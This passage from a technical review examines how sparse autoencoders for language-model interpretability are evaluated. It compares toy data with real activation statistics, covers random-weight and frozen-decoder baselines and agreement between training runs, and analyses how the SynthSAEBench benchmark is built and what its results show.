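where U and G are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and σ is a smooth function such as the GELU. The entries of Ux can have either sign, so the outputs can too. Directions drawn from a whole sphere were a poor match for the model that Conjecture studied, but the sign of their entries is no longer an objection for gated models.

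These outputs are also never exactly zero, so researchers must decide what counts as sparse. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept just enough of each vector's largest entries to make up a fraction p of the sum of its absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They then looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model kept 99% of its accuracy. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the neurons' outputs tolerated more zeros than any other vector in the layer, and larger models generally tolerated more than smaller ones.

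Part of this tolerance could arise without sparse structure. If the entries of a vector follow a normal distribution, the 35% with the smallest absolute values contribute only a tenth of the sum of absolute values. The result is also about neurons, and a model could have sparse features spread over many neurons. It still sets a limit, because whatever the model needs on a given input has to fit in the neurons that remain.

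A few entries in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest, a property the usual toy data lack entirely. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 models from eight families. They used an existing definition of a "massive activation" as an entry above 100 that is also more than 1,000 times the median size in its vector, and they report that 20 of the 24 models have one. By the peaks and medians they list, two of those 20, including Gemma-2-2B, would miss the second threshold, so the count may depend on which layer one inspects. The largest entry ranged from 122 in a small Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B, and in 22 models it was in the residual stream. Model size alone didn't predict how large it was. Toy data scaled to match one model may therefore be far off for another.

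These outliers tend to sit in a fixed dimension at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to remove them by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the outlier reappeared inside that channel. Neurons have milder outliers too. In one mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feedforward networks, *Less is MoE* (2026) found neurons whose outputs exceeded the typical size by a large factor, but that factor was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than for massive activations.

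Outliers have a disproportionate effect on an autoencoder because it is trained to minimise squared error. Chen and colleagues list a peak of 13,248 in a Qwen2.5-7B vector whose median entry is 5. If the few thousand other entries are ordinary in size, this one entry accounts for about 99.9% of the vector's squared length. An autoencoder could achieve high explained variance on such data largely by reproducing one number at the start of each text. Researchers should therefore report results for first tokens separately or leave those tokens out.

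The covariance spectrum lists the variance along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits the spectrum of MLP activations with a power law, in which the k-th direction has variance proportional to k^(−α), and places a sharp transition near α = 1.2. Direct calculation for 3,072 dimensions shows a steep but more gradual change, with the share of directions needed for 80% of the variance falling from 64% at α = 0.5 to 18% at α = 1, 4% at α = 1.2 and 0.4% at α = 1.5. In the residual stream, outliers can dominate the spectrum. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions account for 50–90% of the middle-layer variance in models with very large activation values in those layers, while models without such values need hundreds of directions.

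The table compares these measurements with the equal-frequency version of the 3,200-feature data. The toy values follow from the formula for those data.

| Measurement | Toy data | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of two activation vectors | 0.006 | 0.42 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, after subtracting an autoencoder's offset |
| Entry size that marks the top 1%, divided by the size that marks the top 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 to 4.0 in 24 models |
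| Largest entry divided by the median in its vector | about 10 | above 1,000 in most of 24 models |
| Directions needed for most of the variance | 74 of 100 for 80% | one or two for 50–90% in some models, hundreds in others |

The toy data differ from real activations in every row. Some of the differences are easy to fix. Adding an offset would raise the cosine similarity, and rescaling a dimension would create an outlier. The steep spectrum is harder to interpret because it could come from a few strong, frequent features, many features whose directions cluster, or many that fire together. A normal distribution with the right covariance also reproduces the spectrum exactly, though it contains no sparse features. Matching these statistics therefore fixes known faults in the toy data but doesn't show that the features are realistic.

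### Dependence on earlier tokens

Researchers can use the same recorded activations to test whether successive vectors are independent, an assumption built into toy data. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares activations from two language models with a stationary surrogate, an artificial signal whose statistics are the same at every position in a text.

They first estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the vectors vary there. This dimension rose steadily with position in the real activations and stayed nearly constant in the surrogate. If more dimensions mean more active features, tokens late in a text have more active features than early ones. They also measured how much of a vector lies in the span of the vectors before it. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

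The second result needs a baseline, which Lubana and colleagues also plotted, because even 500 random vectors span 500 dimensions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, they would account for 22% of another random vector's squared length, and for more if the spectrum is steep. In SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions, the figure would be about 65% even though successive vectors are independent. In the 3,200-feature data it would be 100%, because 100 vectors already span the space. Toy and real data can be compared on this measurement only if both have the same number of dimensions.

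Lubana and colleagues argue that an ordinary sparse autoencoder conflicts with both findings. Minimizing its training loss resembles the Bayesian problem of finding the most probable latents given the activations. The squared error corresponds to the likelihood, and the sparsity penalty corresponds to a prior, which specifies how probable different latents are before seeing the activations. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product over tokens. It therefore treats latents at different positions as independent, with the same expected number active at each position.

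It is less clear how much damage these false assumptions do. An ordinary autoencoder processes each vector separately, so with enough data, wrongly assuming independence needn't distort the directions it learns. The changing number of active features is a more direct problem. If a TopK autoencoder's limit on active latents is set for the average position, it is too low for late tokens, and in toy experiments a limit that was too low made the latents mix features.

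Lubana and colleagues describe a related effect. Suppose real activations locally fill a three-dimensional region but the autoencoder can use only two latents at a time. Each pair of latents covers a plane, so the autoencoder has to switch pairs to follow the data, and nearby vectors get different latents. A toy experiment could test how much this matters by letting the number of active features grow along a sequence while everything else stays fixed.

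They also built an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which predicts part of each vector from earlier tokens and describes only the remainder with sparse latents. On web text from layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, it had the same reconstruction error as BatchTopK, and both explained 79% of the variance. But its predicted part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing part of the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.35 for ordinary autoencoders. Since two methods with conflicting assumptions can fit the data equally well, reconstruction error can't show which assumptions are correct. The higher similarity can't show this either, because the researchers designed the method to separate slow from fast changes. They acknowledge that the remainder may not be independent over time.

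### Synthetic activations inside GPT-2

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) tests whether the model processes artificial vectors as it does real ones, which comparing the vectors' statistics does not show. Earlier work had found that when researchers gradually move an early-layer activation towards another real activation, the last layer's output changes little at first and then abruptly. The abrupt change comes later when they move the activation towards a random point.

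Giglemiani and colleagues used GPT-2 small and texts of ten tokens. They took the last token's vector in layer 1 of the residual stream, moved it towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5, and recorded the step at which the last layer's output changed fastest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of several kinds of target:

- another real activation
- a point from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations
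- a sum of randomly chosen autoencoder latents, with strengths copied from a real activation
- the same, but with latents that fire about as often as the originals
- the same again, but also imitating the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others

They compared the results using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

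| Target | Average step of fastest change | KS distance from real targets | KS distance with path length equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal distribution | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Matched firing rates | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Matched rates and cosines | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The third column may overstate how much more realistic synthetic vectors become when they imitate the geometry of the latents, because the targets weren't equally far away and a more distant target tends to produce a later jump. When the team divided every path into 100 equal parts, whatever its length, the advantage of matched cosines largely disappeared. Random latents then came closer to real activations than either matched version, although the paper's text states the opposite.

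In both versions of the test, GPT-2 responds differently to real activations than to normally distributed vectors with the same mean and covariance, so matching the spectrum isn't enough. Sums of latents are more realistic than the normally distributed vectors in both versions, which suggests that the latents capture something the covariance doesn't.

A second experiment started from the synthetic vectors instead of moving towards them. Real activations sit on plateaus, regions where a small change has little effect on the output. The plateaus around synthetic vectors were smaller. Even synthetic vectors with matched cosines gave results much like those for vectors drawn from the normal distribution, and vectors with only matched firing rates did worse. The autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of the difference between real and synthetic vectors. The remaining explanations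 are that the latents are wrong, that the procedure combined them in unnatural ways, or that real activations have structure that no sum of latents describes. The second is at least partly true, because the team hadn't modelled which latents fire together.

The test covers one layer of a small model and very short texts. Later work has addressed separate parts of the problem. Lubana and colleagues added the influence of context, which Giglemiani and colleagues had left for future work. SynthSAEBench models which features fire together, but its vectors come from a formula, and no later layers process them. To apply the GPT-2 test to such data, researchers would need to give the synthetic vectors the dimensions, scale and feature directions of a particular model.

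### Transformers with random weights

A control is data without the structure that a method is supposed to find. If the method also appears to succeed on the control, its success elsewhere is weaker evidence that it works. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). As a stricter control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred.

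Latents for random transformers had automated interpretability scores close to those for trained transformers and much further from those for the noise control. Explained variance and other standard measures followed the same pattern across model sizes. Bricken and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with shuffled weights.

The latents themselves did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens, and this didn't change with depth. A latent that fires only on "Monday" is easy to describe accurately, so it can get a high score without revealing anything the model has learned.

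Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, each with a toy model. The first is that the input already consists of sparse features and a random network preserves them. For a linear layer W this is simple to show. If

a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

then

Wa = c₁(Wf₁) + c₂(Wf₂) + …

The layer changes the directions but leaves the strengths as sparse as before. The second explanation is that random networks strengthen or create such structure. In a small example with three sparse features in two dimensions, the output of a random ReLU network had fewer points between the three arms of the data than the input had. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect dominates in transformers.

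A theorem in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) supports the first explanation in a related setting. When normally distributed data with a power-law spectrum pass through random weights and a polynomial nonlinearity, the spectrum keeps the same exponent, apart from a logarithmic correction. A power-law spectrum in a language model's activations is therefore not evidence that training produced it.

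On this account, the autoencoder correctly recovered token identity, which is a real property of the random transformers' activations. But a good score does not show that the network had learned the features or uses them. The random transformer is the right control for that inference. The noise control is better for testing whether an autoencoder produces features where there are none, because it also removes the regularities of text from the input.

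### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps random directions and learns when each latent should fire.
- The frozen encoder computes each latent's activity from random weights and learns only the firing thresholds and the directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start.

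The baselines' headline scores, which nearly match those of fully trained autoencoders, take the best baseline for each test. No single baseline did that well on all of them, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
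| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on editing but not on probing, where the frozen decoder came close. The frozen decoder did not come close on editing. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, while only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

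The soft-frozen directions are also only partly random. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, but rotating it 37 degrees towards the feature raises that to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues prove that these latents have a negligible chance of being able to align fully with a given feature, but all of them can align partially, which may be enough to edit the model's behaviour. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a cosine of about 0.3 with a feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

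The editing test can hardly distinguish a good autoencoder from a useless one in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The test changes one attribute of a subject, such as the country of a city, and averages two scores: how often the attribute changes as intended, and how often other attributes stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. At those two layers, every autoencoder, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One failed baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, yet it got 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version.

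Similar scores for trained and random cases show only that the metric cannot tell them apart. To conclude that the method learned nothing, we would also need to see no difference on tests known to detect learned features, and several tests do show one. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons across layers and models, the trained autoencoder did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 cases, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each condition had only three training runs, so the non-significant cases are weak evidence of equality. Bricken and colleagues' test of the tokens that a latent promotes and Heap and colleagues' measure of token spread also separated trained models from random ones.

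Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues likewise cite it as a warning about high scores. Other studies question the scores for different reasons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, found that choices in the scoring procedure are the main source of variation in automated interpretability scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that two common benchmark metrics are too unreliable to use.

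Korznikov and colleagues infer too much from the Gemma scores when they take them as a sign that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the toy data. TopK had recovered far more toy features than the other types of autoencoder, but on Gemma its frozen versions scored close to the trained one, as with the other types. If the scores don't show whether an autoencoder has found the features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them in Gemma.

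### Agreement between training runs

If a language model has one set of features and an autoencoder finds them, two runs with different random starts should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that the runs learned different features. Later studies have adopted their procedure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a version that pairs the latents of two autoencoders one to one, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder weights. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings agree and both cosines exceed 0.7 in absolute value. Ignoring the sign is questionable for latents that can't be negative, because opposite directions then stand for different features.

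Any such score needs a baseline, because it uses each latent's best match among thousands of candidates. The average best cosine is about 0.09 for dictionaries of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the sizes that Korznikov and colleagues used for Gemma. It is higher in fewer dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK autoencoders on a 128-dimensional transformer that does modular arithmetic. Agreement between runs eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value, which implies a random value of about 0.30. An agreement of 0.3 would therefore be about chance level for Liu's transformer but well above chance for Gemma.

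Liu also found that agreement takes far longer to develop than good reconstruction. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when directions in different runs were still no more alike than random ones, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same pattern for autoencoders with limited training, where reconstruction looked finished while agreement was within 1.5% of the random baseline. These results make undertraining a more plausible cause of the low agreement that Conjecture saw in 2022, and they mean that a flat loss curve is a poor reason to stop training.

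Random directions drawn evenly from a sphere may still be too easy a baseline. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and the directions learned by two autoencoders will concentrate there even if the autoencoders share no features. If the 73,728 random directions were confined to 200 dimensions, their average best cosine would be about 0.3 instead of 0.09. A stricter baseline would use random directions drawn with the covariance of the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for some of their frozen decoders.

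The average also hides differences between latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar one in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. Unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

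The unstable latents fell in subspaces that the runs shared, so they weren't simply noise. Suppose a group of features fills a plane. One run places four latents in it at right angles, and another run places four at 45 degrees to the first set. The best match for each latent has a cosine of only 0.71, even though both runs found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built toy data with features confined to a low-dimensional subspace and found that the autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual directions. Curved features could produce similar disagreement. When individual latents score low, researchers should therefore compare the subspaces those latents span.

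Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure. An earlier version of the paper adds that suitable choices, such as TopK, can produce high agreement. Measuring agreement would usefully supplement the frozen baselines, because if two soft-frozen latents from different random starts both moved as far as they could towards the same feature, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.36, below the 0.7 criterion.

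Agreement between runs rules out answers that depend on the random start, but it can't establish that the features are right, because errors caused by the method may appear in every run. Absorption and hedging, for example, arise because the training objective favours them.

### Statistics that inherit an autoencoder's errors

Researchers cannot directly measure the properties that matter most in toy experiments, such as how often features fire and which ones fire together. They can estimate these properties from the latents of an autoencoder trained on the language model. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, justified the long tail in their toy data by the firing rates reported for the Gemma Scope autoencoders. This is circular if the toy data is meant to test autoencoders, because the estimates contain the errors that the test should reveal.

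The researcher also chooses the average firing rate, because it equals L0 divided by the number of latents, whatever the language model does. With 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on 0.22% of tokens. With an L0 of 80, it fires on 0.11%.

Correlations between latents can have the wrong sign. In the earlier example of absorption, a parent feature is active on 30% of inputs and its child on 10%, and the correlation between them is +0.51. After absorption, the parent latent fires on the 20% of inputs without the child and the child latent fires on the other 10%. The two latents never fire together, so their correlation is −0.17. Toy data built from these latents would have two mutually exclusive features and no hierarchy. An autoencoder could recover both perfectly, and the researcher would conclude that absorption isn't a problem.

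Some checks avoid the circle entirely, and others only in part:

| Check | Where an autoencoder enters | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of entries, spectrum, dependence on earlier tokens | Nowhere | Which features produced the values |
| Rates and joint occurrence of labelled concepts, counted in the text | Nowhere | Concepts without labels, and whether the model represents the labelled ones |
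| The model's response to synthetic activations | In building the vectors, but not in judging them | Which part of the recipe is wrong |
| Agreement between training runs | In both runs | Errors that every run shares |
| Rates and correlations of latents | In every value | Whether the true features have the same rates and correlations |

Labelled concepts are the most direct way to check rates and correlations. For example, a count over the text shows that the token "short" always starts with S, so if the latents for "short" and "starts with S" never fire together on that token, at least one of them is failing to fire when it should. A linear probe can then test whether the information is present in the activations. But people label concepts they have already thought of, and these may be more common or more clear-cut than the model's typical feature.

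Statistics from an autoencoder are still useful if researchers allow for the autoencoder's errors. They can train the same type of autoencoder, with the same settings, on candidate toy data and on real activations, then compare the firing rates and correlations of the two sets of latents. Any absorption then affects both sets. If the statistics differ, the toy data are wrong in some respect or the training was unequal. If they match, the toy features are one possible explanation of the real latents, though a different set of features might produce the same statistics.

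## Building toy data that resemble real activations

Researchers can't tell from a language model's activations how often its features fire or which ones fire together, so to make realistic toy data they have to get these statistics elsewhere. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso specified the statistics with a formula and chose most of its values themselves, which lets researchers change one property at a time. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) treated words in Wikipedia articles as features, so the correlations came from real text. They then trained a small network to arrange the features' directions.

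### How SynthSAEBench makes a vector

The generator builds each vector in six steps:

1. It draws one normally distributed number per feature. Part of each number comes from a few random factors that all the features share to different degrees, which makes the numbers correlated.
2. It switches a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on how often the feature should fire.
3. It draws a strength for each active feature from a normal distribution and replaces any negative strength with zero.
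4. It switches off every child feature whose parent is off. If several mutually exclusive siblings are still on, it keeps one at random.
5. It multiplies each remaining child's strength by its parent's strength, divided by the parent's average. A strong "dog" therefore makes "golden retriever" strong too.
6. It adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by strength, and adds a fixed offset.

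The fourth step makes children rarer than intended, so the generator raises their firing probabilities in advance. It divides a child's probability by its parent's, then multiplies the result by 1 plus the sum of the siblings' probabilities, each divided by the parent's.

Here is one made-up sample with four features in three dimensions. "Animal" is the parent of "dog" and "bird", which exclude each other, and "snow" is separate. "Animal" and "snow" share one factor with weight 0.6, and the factor is 1.5 in this sample. Each also has its own random number with weight 0.8. That number is 0.25 for "animal" and 1.2 for "snow", so the totals are 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.10 for "animal" and 0.9 + 0.96 = 1.86 for "snow".

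| | Animal | Dog | Bird | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended firing rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the correction | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Threshold | 0.84 | −0.39 | 0.13 | 1.64 |
| Number drawn | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.86 |
| Strength drawn | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Strength after the hierarchy rules | 5.5 | 4.18 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Direction | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
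| Readout along that direction | 8.26 | 4.18 | 0.44 | 7.90 |

All four numbers exceed their thresholds, but "dog" and "bird" can't both stay on, and a random choice keeps "dog". The average strength of "animal" is 5, so the strength of "dog" becomes 3.8 × 5.5/5 = 4.18. Without an offset, the vector is (8.26, 4.18, 3.68). The last row shows the interference, where "animal" and "snow" overlap and inflate each other's readouts, and "bird" has a small reading although it is absent. The correction works well in this example. Over many samples, "dog" would fire on 10.1% of vectors and "bird" on 6.1%.

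### Where the settings come from

The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 10,880 of its features in 128 trees. Each root has four children, each child has four, and so on for three levels below the root. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Few of the settings come from measurements of a language model:

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vectors | 28 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 | Matched to layer 10 of Pythia-160M |
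| Overlap with the closest other feature | About 0.15 on average | Estimated, for a billion features in a model about as wide as Gemma-2-2B |
| Shape of the frequency distribution | Zipfian (a power law) | Taken from power laws in natural data |
| Exponent and limits of the frequencies | 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 | Chosen |
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 and 768 | Chosen, the first as a compromise between scale and speed |
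| Average strength | 5 for common features, falling to 4 for rare ones | Chosen, but consistent with the matched length |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four exclusive children per parent | Chosen |
| Correlations | 25 shared factors, scale 0.1 | Chosen |
| Offset | Random direction, length 0.5 | Chosen |
| Features active at once | About 34 | Follows from the frequencies and the hierarchy |

Only the length is matched to a particular model, and it constrains the other values weakly. For example, 34 perpendicular features of strength 4.8 give a vector of length √34 × 4.8, or about 28, but so do 136 perpendicular features of strength 2.4.

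The estimate of overlap covers only the closest pairs of directions, but interference also depends on how many features are active at once. A model with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma-2-2B, would need about 100 active features to match the benchmark's interference relative to the strength of a feature, and nobody knows whether Gemma-2-2B has that many.

If the frequency list fills the trees level by level, the hierarchy prevents some features from firing at their intended rates. With an exponent of 0.5, a feature four times as far down the list should fire half as often, so four children together should fire about twice as often as their parent. They can't, because at most one of them fires at a time, and only when the parent does. If every feature fired at its intended rate, with the rates scaled linearly between their limits, about 59 features would be active on average. Applying the published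 correction and then the exclusion rule lowers this to about 34, which agrees with the reported value.

The same calculation implies that when a parent fires, one of its children fires with it roughly 95% of the time, whereas in ordinary text people often mention an animal without naming the species. When a parent rarely fires without a child, training pushes an autoencoder more strongly to let the children's latents absorb the parent, so the benchmark may favour methods designed to prevent absorption. Making the children rarer would test this. The published version with a deeper hierarchy doesn't test it, because by the same formulas its parents almost never fire without a child either.

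### Which autoencoders recover the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million vectors each. They deliberately used fewer latents than there were true features, because they expect the same to be true of any autoencoder for a language model. They tested four familiar types of autoencoder and a fifth that uses matching pursuit. At each step, matching pursuit selects the latent whose direction best fits the unexplained part of the vector, then subtracts that latent's contribution.

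The benchmark's official results give these scores at two settings of L0. Over five runs, the standard deviations were all below 0.005.

| Autoencoder | F1, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 25 | Explained variance, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.746 | 0.770 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.753 | 0.789 |
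| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 0.827 |

At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka had the best recovery and nearly the worst reconstruction, while matching pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. About 25 of the 4,096 most frequent features are active on average, so 25 is the natural setting for a dictionary of that size. But BatchTopK and JumpReLU detected features better at 20, which the benchmark's documentation attributes to absorption. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka's lead in F1 shrank from 0.15 to 0.04, and BatchTopK overtook it on MCC. Researchers comparing types of autoencoder should therefore test each at its best L0. Matryoshka's weaker results at low L0 seem to come from dead latents, which a modified training loss reduced but did not eliminate.

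A perfect dictionary of the 4,096 most frequent features would not give the best reconstruction. By a rough calculation from the settings, the remaining features account for about 24% of the variance, so the true directions of the 4,096, with exactly the right strengths, would explain about 76%. Matching pursuit explained 83.5%, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained slightly more than 76%. These methods can exceed 76% by mixing features that have no latent of their own into other features' latents, a failure known as hedging, or by exploiting overlap between directions.

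No autoencoder got an F1 much above 0.88. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on 2 million vectors labelled with the true features. On the 4,096 most frequent features, the probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The vectors therefore contain the information about these features in a form that a linear probe can read. A probe can also read along a direction other than the feature's own, so it can learn to ignore the directions of very common features, and a probe for a child feature can use the parent's direction as extra evidence.

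The experiment gave the autoencoders only one latent for every four features, and hedging is expected under that restriction, so it is too early to attribute the gap to the autoencoders' design and training, as they do. They reply that they want autoencoders to recover features cleanly even with too few latents. This is a reasonable goal for a benchmark, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain with 16,384 latents. Korznikov and colleagues used as many latents as their own data had features, and most of their autoencoders still failed. So the shortage of latents isn't the only obstacle, though their data had far heavier interference.

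### Matching pursuit and overlapping directions

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and kept the features the same. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while the other autoencoders explained less, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it uses chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error without learning the features.

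An estimate shows how easy this is. Suppose the 4,096 latents have completely random directions and no training at all. The one that best fits a given vector has a squared cosine similarity of about 13/D with it, where D is the number of dimensions. Subtracting its contribution removes that share of the squared length, and the next step removes a similar share of what is left. After 25 steps, the share explained is

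1 − (1 − 13/D)²⁵

which is about 73% for 256 dimensions, 35% for 768 and 19% for 1,536. In a crowded space, a patient enough search can thus rebuild most of a vector from directions that have nothing to do with it. A trained dictionary can do better still, and the training loss rewards it for doing so.

An ordinary encoder computes all its scores at once, so it can't choose one latent to correct the error left by another. Researchers have tried to replace it because it is known to be suboptimal at inferring which features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that its simplicity may protect it from this overfitting, which would explain why it is hard to beat. They could detect the overfitting only because they knew the true features and could vary the overlap, whereas on a language model the overfitted autoencoder would have looked better at reconstruction.

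### What changes when the settings change

Matryoshka remained best at recovery and matching pursuit best at reconstruction after nearly every change to the data. This main pattern held when all the firing rates were lowered and when the hierarchy had six levels below the root and two children per parent.

The spread of feature strengths was an exception. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the strengths from 0.5 to 10, directions became easier to learn and MCC rose, but F1 fell because weak firings became hard to distinguish from interference. At the widest spreads, the simple L1 autoencoder had the best MCC, and they don't know why. Since the spread of strengths in a language model is also unknown, this result is a reason to be cautious about L1's poor performance in the standard version.

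Correlation seemed to matter little. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most types and slightly lowered F1, but the correlations in this test were always weak. By the paper's formula, the underlying numbers for two features typically have a correlation of only 0.05, positive or negative, in the standard setting. At +0.05, two features that each fire on 1% of vectors occur together about 1.4 times as often as independent ones. The experiment raises the correlation scale to 0.25, but a numerical safeguard shrinks all the correlations once the scale passes about 0.125, so the typical value never exceeds about 0.08. So the test doesn't show what happens when features are as strongly linked as "bishop" and "rook".

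The benchmark also lacks some properties that researchers have measured in real activations. The average cosine similarity between pairs of its vectors is about 0.03, going by its settings, compared with 0.42 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small. It has no massive outliers, no noise and no dependence between successive vectors. Some of these properties are easy to add. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dataset of 100 features in 50 dimensions with a constant vector added to every sample. That vector has a single non-zero entry, large enough to make the average vector up to 50 times as long as the spread around it. In SynthSAEBench, the average vector is about a fifth as long as the spread.

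Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge other limits. They had to guess many of the settings, and they assume linear features, simplify the correlations and hierarchy, and model no geometry beyond random overlap. They worry most that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model, which no list of settings can cover. The benchmark is still useful when a test requires known answers. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses it to check the scores that researchers apply to language models.

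### Words as features

Prieto and colleagues call their dataset Bag-of-Words Superposition. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for every word that occurs in them and a 0 for every other word. There are about 1.6 million training samples, but neighbouring samples share most of their text, so far fewer are independent. A sample covers more than a thousand words of text on average, so it probably has hundreds of active features, compared with 34 in SynthSAEBench.

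They then compressed the samples with the same kind of network that Elhage and colleagues had used in 2022. Here the input f has 10,000 entries, one per word, and the compressed vector Wf has m. With wᵢ, column i of W, as the direction of word i, the network reconstructs that word as

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum over the other words is the interference. In the toy models of 2022, interference was mostly something to keep small or remove with the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues show that it can help when features are correlated.

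Two words that always occur together can be represented in one dimension if each has a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71. When both are present, each contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and, through interference, 0.5 to the other's, so both are reconstructed as exactly 1. The total squared weight is 1, whereas two perpendicular directions would need 2.

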